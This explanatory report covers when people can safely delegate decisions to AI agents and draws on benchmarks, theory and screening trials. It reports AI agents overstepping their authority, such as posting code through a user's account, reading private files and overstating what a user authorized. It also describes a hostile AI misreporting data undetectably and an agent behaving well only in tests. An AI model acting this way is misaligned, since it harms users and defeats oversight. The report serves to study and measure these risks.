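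However, the net score is a poor guide in such comparisons. It is formally defined as the value of the winning gambles refused minus the expected payoff, so it counts each missed win twice against a cautious principal. In one of the paper's examples, a box holds −$400, $25, $100 or $225, and Alice leaves it shut because the average is negative. Bob looks into another box first, and charges $50. His net score is better, so the paper concludes that Alice should delegate. Yet the payoffs in its case-by-case table average −$2.08, compared with $0 if she keeps the decision. The table also deducts the fee only when Bob opens the box. If he collected it every time, she would lose about $27 on average.

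Bob's utility is the square root of the amount, with a minus sign for losses, so it shrinks large losses as much as large gains. After seeing the $25 elsewhere, he opens a box whose possible contents average −$25. This undercuts the paper's claim that his risk aversion shields Alice from the −$400. A principal who wants to know whether delegation pays should compare expected payoffs directly, including fees.

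### Whether AI systems have stable preferences

The framework assumes that both parties maximize expected utility with consistent beliefs and values. Herrmann and colleagues concede that AI systems may not do so, and argue that universal delegation would then be even harder to justify. That argument is reasonable for the theorem, but limited delegation depends more on the assumption. Alice could cope with a Bob whose bias changed from box to box, provided she knew how often each bias occurred. But she needs some reason to think that the pattern she has seen in his choices will hold for the boxes she gives him.

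Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, measured AI models' attitudes to risk. They offered each model a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with even odds, and recorded the sure amount at which it switched from one to the other. On a gamble for 20 tokens or nothing, rewording the question made no difference to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which chose almost exactly by expected value. The switching point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 differed by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or one at a time.

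Both models became more cautious as the stakes grew. As the gamble's expected value rose from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from risk-neutral to giving up about 8% of that value for certainty, and Claude Opus 5 went from giving up about 5% to 15%. Stable preferences could explain this, since a fixed utility function can produce growing caution. But a principal who tests an agent on small sums and then hands over her savings may get more caution than she expected. The shifts caused by presentation are harder to reconcile with the theory, because the options stay the same.

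The researchers also tested realistic scenarios. Rewording the prompt changed the models' choices little when a poor result had a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing, but much more when the prompt left open whether to maximize a number or act with restraint. In some of the scenarios where choices varied more, most of the variation came from adding a sentence that named the goal. The comparison covers only three scenarios of each kind, but it suggests that Marta would get more predictable choices by telling the assistant what to aim for.

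Evidence on values more broadly is mixed. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a single ranking to each of seven models' stated choices, and the rankings correctly predicted 94% of held-out choices. The paper also reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behavior. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) used a harder test. It compared seven versions of an outcome, ranging from least to most desirable, with the same unrelated statement. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. GPT-5.4 passed in 41% of comparisons without reasoning and 59% with it, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed in 74% with reasoning. These figures exaggerate the incoherence, because one small dip in how often a model chooses a better version counts as a failure, but they show that a good fit to one set of choices can fail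 to hold when the options change slightly.

Models differ in their risk preferences, as they do in their biases between products. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports differences large enough that models rank investment portfolios differently, so a more accurate model is not necessarily a better delegate.

### Rare disasters and hostile agents

A principal can account for rare disasters in an expected payoff, or weigh them heavily in a utility function, only if she has some idea how likely they are. Mikaelson and colleagues used only gambles with even odds, so their results don't show how models treat small chances of extreme outcomes. Suppose the unbiased Bob, who earns Alice 0.33 more per box than she would earn alone, also has a one in a thousand chance on each box of making an error that reduces her payoff by 400. The expected loss of 0.40 per box is larger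 than the 0.33 gain. But if she first tried him on 200 boxes, she would have an 82% chance of never seeing the error. Herrmann and colleagues accept that learning by trial works less well as the stakes rise.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a more cautious rule for high-stakes work, which is to delegate a task only if the upper end of the confidence range for the AI's error is acceptable. If Marta can tolerate wrong bookings 10% of the time and thinks the rate is about 5% but could be 15%, she would delegate based on the average but not under the cautious rule. The drawback is that she gets no evidence about how the assistant would do on tasks she never delegates. She could get some by having it recommend bookings for a while and comparing them with her own.

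Fudenberg and Liang also look beyond a single average, and consider an AI that may be hostile. Suppose 40% of patients need a treatment, and each correct treatment has a payoff of 1 and each unnecessary one a payoff of −1. The designer gives the AI a trait that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and the smaller group contains exactly the patients in need. An aligned AI reports this, for an average payoff of 0.4 per patient. A hostile one reports that two thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, which matches the overall rate in the designer's records, so a check against past data would not expose the lie. The designer then treats the wrong 60%, for an average payoff of −0.6 per patient.

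If the designer could only give the AI this trait or nothing, the designer should give it the trait when the chance of hostility is below 40%. Fudenberg and Liang's result also allows options in between. The designer should still provide the full trait when the chance is below one third, and no extra information when it is above one half. When the chance is moderate, between one third and one half, the best choice is a trait that singles out only about 20% of patients, which limits both the possible benefit and the possible harm to 0.2. Total hostility is an extreme assumption for a commercial assistant, because its commission would usually give it some reason to keep Marta as a customer.

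Ordinary misalignment can also do great harm without hostility. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* identifies conditions under which leaving anything out of an agent's objective can make the principal worse off without limit. An assistant told only to cut costs might keep sacrificing Marta's sleep for ever smaller savings. Bob can't harm Alice without limit, because he only decides whether to open a box whose worst content is −5. The paper also finds that the principal can benefit again once some of those conditions no longer hold, and presents this as support for agents that avoid side effects and keep learning what the principal wants.

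*Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* studies a principal who can neither restrict what an AI agent does nor punish it, so she relies on testing it before deployment. She gives the agent simulated tasks without telling it whether they are real. As Fudenberg and Liang summarize the result, if the agent has imperfect recall and she can run enough tests, she does as well as if she knew its values. Misaligned agents either reveal their misalignment or behave well to avoid detection. The result requires that the agent be unable to tell a test from a real task. Otherwise, it could behave well in every test and pursue its own aims once deployed.

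## Tests of whether AI agents stay within their authority

A principal can test how an agent behaves even if she cannot find out what it values. Zhang and colleagues released AuthorizationBench in October 2026 to measure how often agents take unauthorized actions when no software stops them. That rate matters to Marta when only her instructions set a limit, as with her ban on deleting mail.

### How AuthorizationBench works

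Each task in the benchmark has an authorization contract that lists the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it, and the actions that are out of scope. In one task, the user asks the agent to find out why a program won't compile and to consult a forum. The agent completes the task by reporting the correct fix, and it oversteps if it posts on the forum through the user's account. One agent posted a reply containing sensitive code through the user's account and then reported the correct fix. The benchmark measures completion and overstepping separately, so this run counts as both completed and out of scope.

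The researchers collected 44 documented cases of overstepping from social media, news reports, legal and policy documents, and research papers. They turned each case into a task and then made 242 variants by changing the setting, the harm the forbidden action would do, or the pressure on the agent to overstep. Two of the 14 kinds of pressure are malicious: a planted message that commands the forbidden action, and a forged policy or approval. The other 12 are ordinary and include a vague instruction, an expired instruction that is still in the agent's memory, and a permitted route that takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut.

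The agents work in a sandbox, a simulated environment with mock services. The sandbox never blocks the forbidden action, because blocking it would hide whether the agent would have held back. The agent can always finish the task by permitted means. Nothing the agent reads warns it against the forbidden action. A language model plays the user, who does not monitor the work but replies when the agent asks something, approving proposals within the scope and refusing those on the list. The run continues after the task is complete, since some agents overstep only then.

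Zhang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM 5.3, each at low and high reasoning effort. They ran every model in OpenHands, OpenAI's Agents SDK and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, three agent frameworks that give a model its tools and run it step by step. Each model attempted 286 tasks at each effort level in each framework, for a total of 6,864 runs.

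### How often the agents overstepped

Agents took an out-of-scope action in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's framework. The table gives percentages of runs. Its two pressure columns cover 87 matched pairs of tasks, and the other columns cover the whole benchmark.

| Model | Out of scope, low effort | Out of scope, high effort | Out of scope, malicious instructions | Out of scope, ordinary pressure | Asked the user before finishing | Completed the task |
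|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0 | 13.9 | 11.7 | 18.4 | 43.2 | 95.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.2 | 19.6 | 17.2 | 25.1 | 45.6 | 95.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.7 | 19.6 | 16.5 | 21.6 | 8.3 | 83.1 |
| GLM 5.3 | 24.1 | 23.2 | 24.9 | 28.7 | 30.0 | 94.8 |
| All | 19.3 | 19.1 | 17.6 | 23.5 | 31.8 | 92.2 |

Across the 24 combinations of model, effort and framework, how often agents completed their tasks was uncorrelated with how often they overstepped their scope. GLM 5.3 completed almost as many tasks as GPT-5.6 Sol but overstepped much more often. Agents also overstepped on tasks they did not finish. When a user asked for a quarterly target figure, Gemini 3.8 Flash searched outside its workspace, read a private finance file and ran out of steps.

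More reasoning made almost no difference overall, but GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped less at high effort and Claude Sonnet 5 overstepped more. Both changes were statistically significant. A principal therefore can't assume that more reasoning will make an agent more careful about its authority.

In all four models, ordinary pressures led to more overstepping than malicious instructions did. One plausible reason is that developers train models to resist planted commands, whereas an old instruction from the user looks legitimate because it once was. Agents overstepped about as often when the forbidden action would do direct harm (17.9%) as when it would not (20.8%), and the difference could be due to chance.

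These results do not cover the most capable models. For some of those, the evidence comes from Anthropic's own assessments, which use different measures, so the rates are not comparable. *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of the company's system card from June 2026, reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of a later system card, Mythos 5.1 did better than Sonnet 5 on automated tests of alignment and slightly worse than Opus 5. Its relative weakness was accepting claims of authorization it could not verify. It also sometimes worked around broken permission checks, in some cases by overstating what the user had authorized.

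### Whether asking first keeps agents in scope

Zhang and colleagues found that agents that consulted the user before completing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, against 21.6% for the rest. After the researchers adjusted for model, framework, effort and domain, the odds of overstepping were still 40% lower among agents that asked. They could not adjust for how obvious the boundary was in each task, and an obvious boundary may make an agent both more likely to ask and less likely to overstep. Because the agents chose when to ask, this association does not show that Marta's assistant would overstep less if she made it ask more often.

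The timing of the questions also makes it hard to tell whether asking prevents overstepping. Agents contacted the user at some point in 313 of the runs in which they overstepped, but in 214 of these (68.4%) they did so only after the first out-of-scope action, too late to prevent it. Counting those 214 runs as if the agent had never asked would make asking look more effective, but the comparison would be unfair, because an agent that oversteps in its first step has no chance to ask beforehand. An experiment that made agents ask in a random half of runs would settle whether asking reduces overstepping.

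Even then, the result would apply to an ideal user, because the simulated user answers every question, knows exactly what is out of scope and never gets tired of refusing. A person like Marta might approve the tenth request of the day without reading it.

### What these tests miss

AuthorizationBench uses a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to judge each run. A person labeled 100 runs without seeing Claude's verdicts and agreed with it on 97 about whether the agent had overstepped. In one disputed case, the user had asked the AI agent to send performance dates to a booking agent, and the AI agent also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. The person judged this out of scope, but Claude did not. Three errors in 100 could move the overall rate of overstepping by up to three percentage points, which could change the ranking of models with similar rates.

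Other ways of judging have their own weaknesses. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used fixed rules to judge about 7,500 runs of coding agents. A person relabeled 50 of those runs and found that the rules had caught every real case, but about a quarter of the runs they flagged were false alarms. *APort Vault* (2026), a test of agents that make payments, used a panel of judges whose verdicts at one level of the test agreed little better than chance. The paper recommends testing for changes that software can check directly, such as whether money moved.

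Most of the tasks are also constructed, with only 44 of the 286 coming directly from documented cases. All 286 run on mock services for at most 35 steps, so the benchmark cannot detect an agent that gradually drifts out of scope over weeks. Models, including some of those tested, wrote much of the material. GPT-5.6 Sol, which helped write the scenarios, had the lowest rate of overstepping, but GLM 5.3, which drafted the contracts, had the highest, so there is no clear sign that writing the material helped a model do better on the test.

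The benchmark does not support Zhang and colleagues' claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one, because every task contains a pressure to overstep and most of Marta's errands don't. The benchmark also misses overstepping that nobody anticipated, because the researchers fixed the boundaries in advance and the judge counts only the out-of-scope actions listed for each task. The 19.2% may therefore be too high or too low as an estimate for everyday use, and it is more useful for comparing agents under pressure. It also leaves out agents that persuade the user to widen the scope, which belong in tests of manipulation.

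Agents may overstep more often when they have to infer their limits than when those limits are written down. Qu and colleagues gave agents pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they stated what the user consented to. In Anthropic's Claude Code, removing the statement raised the rate of overstepping from 0.0% to 17.1% with the model GLM-4.6, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers treat this as a problem for benchmarks, because an agent can check its actions against the statement without inferring any boundary. The result is encouraging for principals, since writing down the scope takes little effort. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because the 76 scenarios were hand-picked and the 17.1-point effect with GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 points when the researchers also varied the wording, files and distractions at random.

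The framework mattered even more in that study. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, and in 27.7% in Claude Code. In AuthorizationBench, the averages for the three frameworks ranged only from 18.1% to 19.7%. The two studies used different models and tasks, and probably different permission settings, so a principal should test the exact configuration she plans to use.

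Written limits are hardest to respect when they make the task impossible. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell and Harley, 2026) contains 30 security tasks in which the agent can reach its goal only by leaving the stated scope, so the right response is to stop. Caldwell and Harley run each task with and without the scope. The run without it shows whether the agent can reach the goal at all, so they don't mistake a lack of ability for restraint. Marta's assistant would face the same test if every flight to London cost more than the cap.

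These rates do not apply to actions that software blocks. *APort Vault* recorded no unpermitted transfers in 69,297 cases when a separate layer checked each payment against a policy. The agents requested transfers at similar rates with and without the layer, which suggests that the layer prevented the unpermitted transfers and the agents were no more restrained.

### How many clean runs justify dropping review

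A benchmark can warn Marta against an agent, but it can't tell her whether her own assistant is reliable enough to buy train tickets unsupervised. For that she needs a record of its decisions on her own tasks. Suppose each decision fails with probability p. The probability that n independent decisions all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

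(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the approximation to surgeons who had seen no complications in a series of more than 30 operations. The exact formula is better for shorter records.

Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, apply the exact formula to AI agents. They criticize the rule of thumb that ten clean approvals are enough, because ten clean runs are consistent with a failure rate as high as 25.9%. Ruling out a rate above 5% takes 59 clean runs, and ruling out a rate above 0.5% takes 598. The 25.9% upper bound differs from the chance that the next run fails. If Marta considered every failure rate equally likely at the start, she should put that chance at 1 in 12,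 or about 8%, after ten clean runs.

Suppose that she caps tickets at $200, that a wrong ticket costs her the full $200, and that checking a booking takes $3 worth of her time. Let L be the loss from a failure and c the cost of a review, and assume that her review catches every error. Dropping review saves her c on each decision and adds an expected loss of pL, so it pays if p is below c/L. Her record shows only that p is below about 3/n. To be confident that dropping review pays, she therefore needs

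n ≥ 3L/c.

A $200 cap requires 200 clean runs, and a $500 cap requires 500. Her $4,000 cap on whole trips would require 4,000, which would take 200 years at 20 trips a year. Conversely, n clean runs support a cap of nc/3, so after 60 clean bookings she could stop checking tickets under $60.

This rule is cautious, but *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% upper bounds to be conservative can backfire when the bounds are used to make decisions. It recommends using everything one knows about the likely rate. If Marta again starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, her expected failure rate after n clean runs is 1/(n + 2), and dropping review for $200 tickets saves money on average after 65 runs instead of 200. This answer depends on her starting assumption, which may be wrong, but she could reasonably take that risk for train tickets.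 The stricter rule makes more sense when she has no good basis for an estimate or when a mistake would be too harmful to risk.

Tests without failures can't justify much trust when the possible failure is rare and disastrous. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports RAND's estimate that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The same formula gives this figure, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. Taneja and Weber would therefore never let an agent earn unattended authority over 13 of their 33 classes of action, including destructive commands and access to credentials.

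### How the calculation can fail

The runs may not be independent. If 150 of Marta's 200 clean bookings are for the same Tuesday train, she has learned little about the assistant's other bookings. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 tasks three times with every model setting and framework, and agents completed them within scope in 75.7% of single runs. If the runs were independent and each had that chance of success, 43% of the pairings of agent and task would have succeeded all three times, but 63.6% did. Agents tended to fail repeatedly on the same tasks, so repeating a task they handle well reveals little about how they handle the others. In *APort Vault*, a single session produced 47.9% of the outcomes at three levels of the test, and treating each outcome as separate evidence would have made the results look far more certain than they were.

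The runs may also be unrepresentative. Two hundred bookings in a quiet spring don't show what the assistant will do during a rail strike. Average scores can also hide particular weaknesses, such as a kind of request that the agent handles badly. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) reports a small demonstration in which an AI judge scored the quality of an agent's professional advice. The average score was 0.957 on the original topics and 0.930 on a new topic, but on the new topic the score for giving a clear and realistic next step was only 0.770.

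A record without failures means little if nobody would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to medical evidence, advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. A wrong ticket is obvious on the day of travel, but Marta may not learn for months that the assistant conceded a point in a contract dispute. Her record should therefore exclude decisions whose consequences she has not yet seen.

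Starting again after a failure also weakens the evidence. Under Taneja and Weber's scheme, a rejected action resets the count to zero. They calculate that an agent that fails 5% of the time needs 392 approvals on average to reach 59 in a row. They present this as the burden of the scheme, but it also means that such an agent will eventually pass a test designed to rule it out. Even an agent that fails 10% of the time would pass after about 5,000 approvals on average. The 95% confidence applies to a single series whose length Marta fixes in advance. She could instead decide at the outset to allow one failure, which for a $200 cap would take about 316 runs.

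Human review doesn't catch every error. *READY or Not* (2026) gives the review step its own success rate, which a company can measure or assume. Suppose Marta notices only 70% of wrong bookings. After 200 bookings in which she noticed nothing wrong, the true failure rate could be as high as 2.1% instead of 1.5%. This does not change the number of runs she needs before dropping review, because missed errors raise the possible failure rate by the same factor that they reduce the benefit of review. But she may be losing more than she thinks whether or not she reviews, which could be a reason not to delegate these bookings at all.

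The record must also show what the assistant proposed before anyone corrected it. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) uses the term "masking" for the mistake of judging an agent by its corrected work. Suppose an agent is right two thirds of the time and a reviewer catches 70% of its errors. The work that reaches the customer is then 90% correct. A manager who sees only this figure might remove the reviewer, and a third of the work would then be wrong. In Azevedo's simulations, a policy based on corrected results granted 36% too much authority. The simulations use the same assumptions as the theory, so they confirm the arithmetic but don't measure how often real companies make this mistake.

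Finally, L may not be the largest possible loss. A $200 cap limits the price of a ticket, but a wrong ticket could also make Marta miss a meeting. Small losses also add up. Taneja and Weber point out that at a failure rate of 0.5%, 1,000 unattended actions bring five failures on average, with a 99.3% chance of at least one. An agent that earns authority separately for many kinds of action also gets many chances to pass by luck. With 100 kinds, they expect about five wrong grants in the worst case, where the agent's true failure rate is at the limit for every kind.

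### Running in parallel and widening scope in stages

Marta can avoid masking by running the assistant in parallel. It chooses a ticket for each trip, but she chooses and books her own, then compares the two. She should choose before seeing the assistant's choice, which might influence hers. This gives her a record of the assistant's uncorrected decisions, and its mistakes do her no harm. However, she saves no time during the test and never finds out how the tickets she didn't buy would have worked out. Parallel running also can't test what the assistant would do after booking, such as how it would handle a cancellation.

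In Weber and Taneja's scheme, an agent first only observes, then produces drafts that a person reviews in full, then proposes actions that a person approves, and finally acts alone under monitoring. It moves through these stages separately for each skill, so Marta's assistant could buy train tickets alone while she still approves its hotel bookings. The later promotions require a low rate of corrections and a person's explicit authorization. If quality falls, the system demotes the agent automatically, without waiting for a person to notice the problem.

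One of the proposed conditions needs changing because it requires the agent's correction rate to be lower than it was three evaluation periods earlier. An agent that needed no corrections from the beginning could never qualify. A fixed limit on the rate, measured over enough runs, would be better.

Developers are already using or proposing similar arrangements. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes an agent for scientific computing that may read data and edit files in the user's own directories without asking, but needs approval for every job it submits. Its developers will relax the approval requirement only for classes of action the agent has shown it can carry out without human correction. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends widening authority one step at a time and always requiring approval for some actions, even if the agent has a good record. For Marta, the next step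 after $200 train tickets might be $300 ones. A record of booking cheap local trains would be weak evidence of how the agent would handle international flights, even at the same price.

Azevedo's formula distributes delegated work to minimize the burden of oversight while meeting a quality target. It assigns the largest share to tasks on which the agent succeeds about 75% of the time, and less to those it does better or worse. This is a plausible guide to where reviewers should spend their time, but a strange rule for granting authority, because it would delegate little of the work that the agent almost never gets wrong. A simpler calculation in the paper is more useful. If an agent is right 55% of the time, a reviewer catches 65% of its errors and the target is 80%, then people must review at least 85% of its output, which leaves little point in discussing autonomy until the agent improves.

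### Audits and retesting

Once Marta stops reviewing every booking, she can check a random sample. Checking one in ten reduces the cost of review from $3 to 30 cents a booking, but she discovers problems later. If the failure rate rose to 5%, she would find the first error after 200 bookings on average. The assistant would have made about ten errors by then, costing up to $2,000. If she checked every second booking, she would find the first error after about 40 bookings, when the assistant had made about two. She should therefore check more bookings just after each extension of the assistant's scope and fewer as its record grows. The assistant must not be able to predict which bookings she will check.

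The reviewer needs checking too. Weber and Taneja note that a low correction rate may mean a competent agent or a reviewer who has stopped paying attention, and they recommend occasionally planting known errors. If a company plants 20 wrong bookings and the reviewer catches 14, it can estimate that review catches roughly 70% of errors.

Evidence also goes out of date. In Azevedo's model, the time an agent can safely work without intervention is its margin above the quality target divided by the rate at which its quality declines. In one example, a reconstructed software project, at most 86% of the work could be correct and the target was 75%. Subtracting another 4.6 percentage points for the complexity of the workflow left a margin of 6.4 points. With quality falling by 1.2 points per period, someone would have to intervene after about five periods. The formula overestimated the time by about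 20% even in Azevedo's own simulations, so it is safer to intervene earlier.

A model update can change an agent's behavior overnight, and a schedule based on gradual decline won't catch that. The earlier clean runs then come from a version no longer in use. *Soei* (2026) proposes replaying recorded tasks after a change to a coding agent and automatically reducing the agent's authority if the results get worse. Marta could likewise have the new version choose tickets for her 200 past bookings in an afternoon without buying any, provided she had saved the fares and timetables that the old version saw. She should add some harder cases, because an update may leave routine bookings unchanged but alter what the assistant does when no ticket fits the cap. The same retest is needed after a change of framework, tool or permission setting, given how much the same model's behavior varied between frameworks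 in Qu and colleagues' study.

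## Trials of whether delegating improves decisions

Two hundred bookings without a mistake show that Marta's assistant is reliable, but not that it does better than she would. Testing that requires comparing the results when a person decides alone, an AI decides alone, a person decides with the AI's advice, and the two divide the cases between them. A pilot without a control group doesn't allow that comparison, and a trial in which the AI only advised is weak evidence about letting it decide.

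### Selective delegation

In selective delegation, the AI decides the cases it handles reliably and passes the rest to a person. Suppose Marta sorts 1,000 emails into urgent and not urgent and gets 8% wrong. An AI assistant is confident about 700 of them and gets 2% of those wrong, but it gets 12% of the other 300 wrong.

| Who decides | Errors on the 700 | Errors on the 300 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
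| Marta | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| The assistant | 14 | 36 | 50 |
| The assistant on the 700, Marta on the 300 | 14 | 24 | 38 |
| The same split, but Marta copies the assistant | 14 | 36 | 50 |

When Marta and the assistant split the emails, she reads 300 instead of 1,000, and together they make fewer errors than either would alone. If she just copies the assistant's guesses on those 300, the total rises back to 50 errors and the time she spent is wasted.

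The example assumes that Marta gets 8% of the hard emails wrong, the same as for the easy ones. But emails that are hard for the assistant may be hard for her too. If she got 12% of the 300 wrong, the split would produce 50 errors, as many as if the assistant had sorted everything. The example also assumes that the assistant's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. If the assistant picked its 700 emails at random, it would get about 5% of them wrong, and the total would be 59 even if Marta's error rate were 8%.

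People become less careful when they use an AI, though they may not copy it outright. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes an account of an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 recruiters judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. Recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI or none.

Even a careful person can make worse decisions after taking advice, because people tend to count shared information twice. If Marta and the assistant both think an email is urgent because of its subject line, their agreement is hardly stronger evidence than one opinion. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this mistake and finds that a sufficiently capable AI does better alone than a person it advises. If their information overlaps heavily, the AI does better alone as soon as it is better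 than the unaided person. An ideal reasoner, who combined the two opinions correctly, would always add something to the AI's judgment.

### A test with fact-checkers

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested selective delegation directly. Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, and were paid 35 cents for each correct answer. They could search the web. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment ran in 2024, had no internet access and estimated the probability that each statement was true.

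In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's estimate. When the estimate was 50%, they were right 62% of the time, so their judgment added something to the AI's estimate. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it. The researchers therefore left statements with confident estimates to the AI and those with uncertain estimates to people, and tested this split against other arrangements on 2,000 new participants. The table gives the percentage of statements judged correctly. Its last column contains the researchers' later estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol with web access.

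| Arrangement | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 68.9 | |
| Person sees the AI's estimate and decides every case | 72.3 | 83.0 |
| AI alone | 73.3 | 86.4 |
| AI decides confident cases, person decides the rest unaided | 74.7 | |
| AI decides confident cases, person sees its estimate on the rest | 74.9 | 86.7 |

Advice helped people, but they still did slightly worse than the AI alone. Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about and leaving the rest to people did better than both. Showing people the AI's estimate on the cases they kept added only 0.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance, so nearly all the benefit came from dividing the cases. The split also reduced the average time people spent per statement from about 45 seconds to 20. However, nobody acted on the AI's decisions. The researchers calculated how often the AI would be right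 on its confident cases and combined that with the participants' results.

People did badly on the confident cases mainly because they overrated their own judgment. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while giving the AI's estimate its proper weight would have added only 0.1. Professionals may differ. In an earlier experiment, radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight and ignored its overlap with their own (abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration*, 2023). That experiment still led to a similar recommendation, which was to assign each case to a radiologist or to the AI, but rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance.

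The estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol combine its answers on 5,000 statements with the way people responded to GPT-4o's estimates, so they are predictions, not a second trial. The best split would still give people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5%, but it would beat the AI alone by less than half a point. Errors in the answer key could easily outweigh that difference. When the researchers checked 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the key, they judged the key wrong or ambiguous in 12. For this task, the case for keeping people involved is now weak unless their time is nearly free or someone has to be accountable for the result.

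In a 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone. According to *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), whether a combination gains or loses depends on the type of task and on how good the person and the AI are relative to each other. Having an AI advise a weak decision-maker can therefore improve that person's results and still be the wrong arrangement if the AI would have done better alone.

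### Who chooses which cases to hand over

In the fact-checking experiment, a rule based on the AI's confidence divided the cases, whereas Marta's record of limits has her decide in advance what to hand over. *Cognitive Challenges in Human–AI Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) compared delegation by the AI with delegation by people on an image-classification task. Results improved when the AI passed cases to people, but not when people passed cases to the AI, because they misjudged which images they could classify themselves.

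In an experiment reported in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people delegated more when they thought the AI was accurate and less when they felt sure of themselves. That is sensible if their confidence is justified, but people as overconfident as the fact-checkers will keep many cases they should hand over.

People also have to decide what to delegate using only the categories they can see. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) models a person who compares the AI's average performance with her own in each visible category, then delegates the whole category or none of it. Marta can tell that an email comes from a client, but not that the assistant will misread its scanned attachment. If the assistant handles most client emails well, she will delegate the ones with scans too. The assistant might recognize a bad scan and pass that email back to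 her.

So Marta should set the outer limits and let the assistant hand back cases that fall within them, but she shouldn't assume its stated confidence is accurate. Agarwal and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o's raw scores using a database of almost 42,000 statements with known answers, so that statements it rated 80% likely were true about 80% of the time. Marta has no such database, and an assistant that earns commission would have a reason to sound sure. As a small substitute, she can use the bookings she checked during a parallel run to compare how often the assistant was right when it was confident and when it wasn't.

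### Trials in breast screening

The largest trials are in breast screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The AI systems are specialized image readers rather than language models, and the decisions they are allowed to make vary considerably.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. The AI decided whether a second radiologist would read an examination, but radiologists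 always decided whether to call a woman back for more tests.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The trial tested whether AI support was no more than 20% worse. It met that standard, since the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, but it did not show that AI support reduces them. Screening with AI caught a larger share of cancers (80.5% against 73.8%) and correctly cleared the same share of healthy women (98.5%). *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading. These results are good evidence for letting an AI decide when a second opinion is unnecessary, but not for letting it decide alone.

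In a Spanish trial, reported in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), the AI counted examinations it classed as low risk as normal without a radiologist, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The trial compared this with standard double reading on the same 31,301 women. The AI strategy reduced radiologists' work by 63.6% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3. But it also called back more women, and its recall rate failed the trial's test of being no worse than standard reading. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, gives the recall rates as 5.5% and 4.8%. For every 1,000 women, the strategy found one more cancer and caused about six more false alarms. Many women would accept that, but the choice depends on how they weigh the extra cancer found against the extra false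 alarms, not on accuracy alone.

Because both strategies covered every woman, radiologists also read the examinations the AI had cleared. The trial therefore shows what the AI's decisions would have led to while protecting the women from its mistakes, much like Marta's parallel run. It can't show how radiologists would behave if they knew nobody would look at the cleared examinations.

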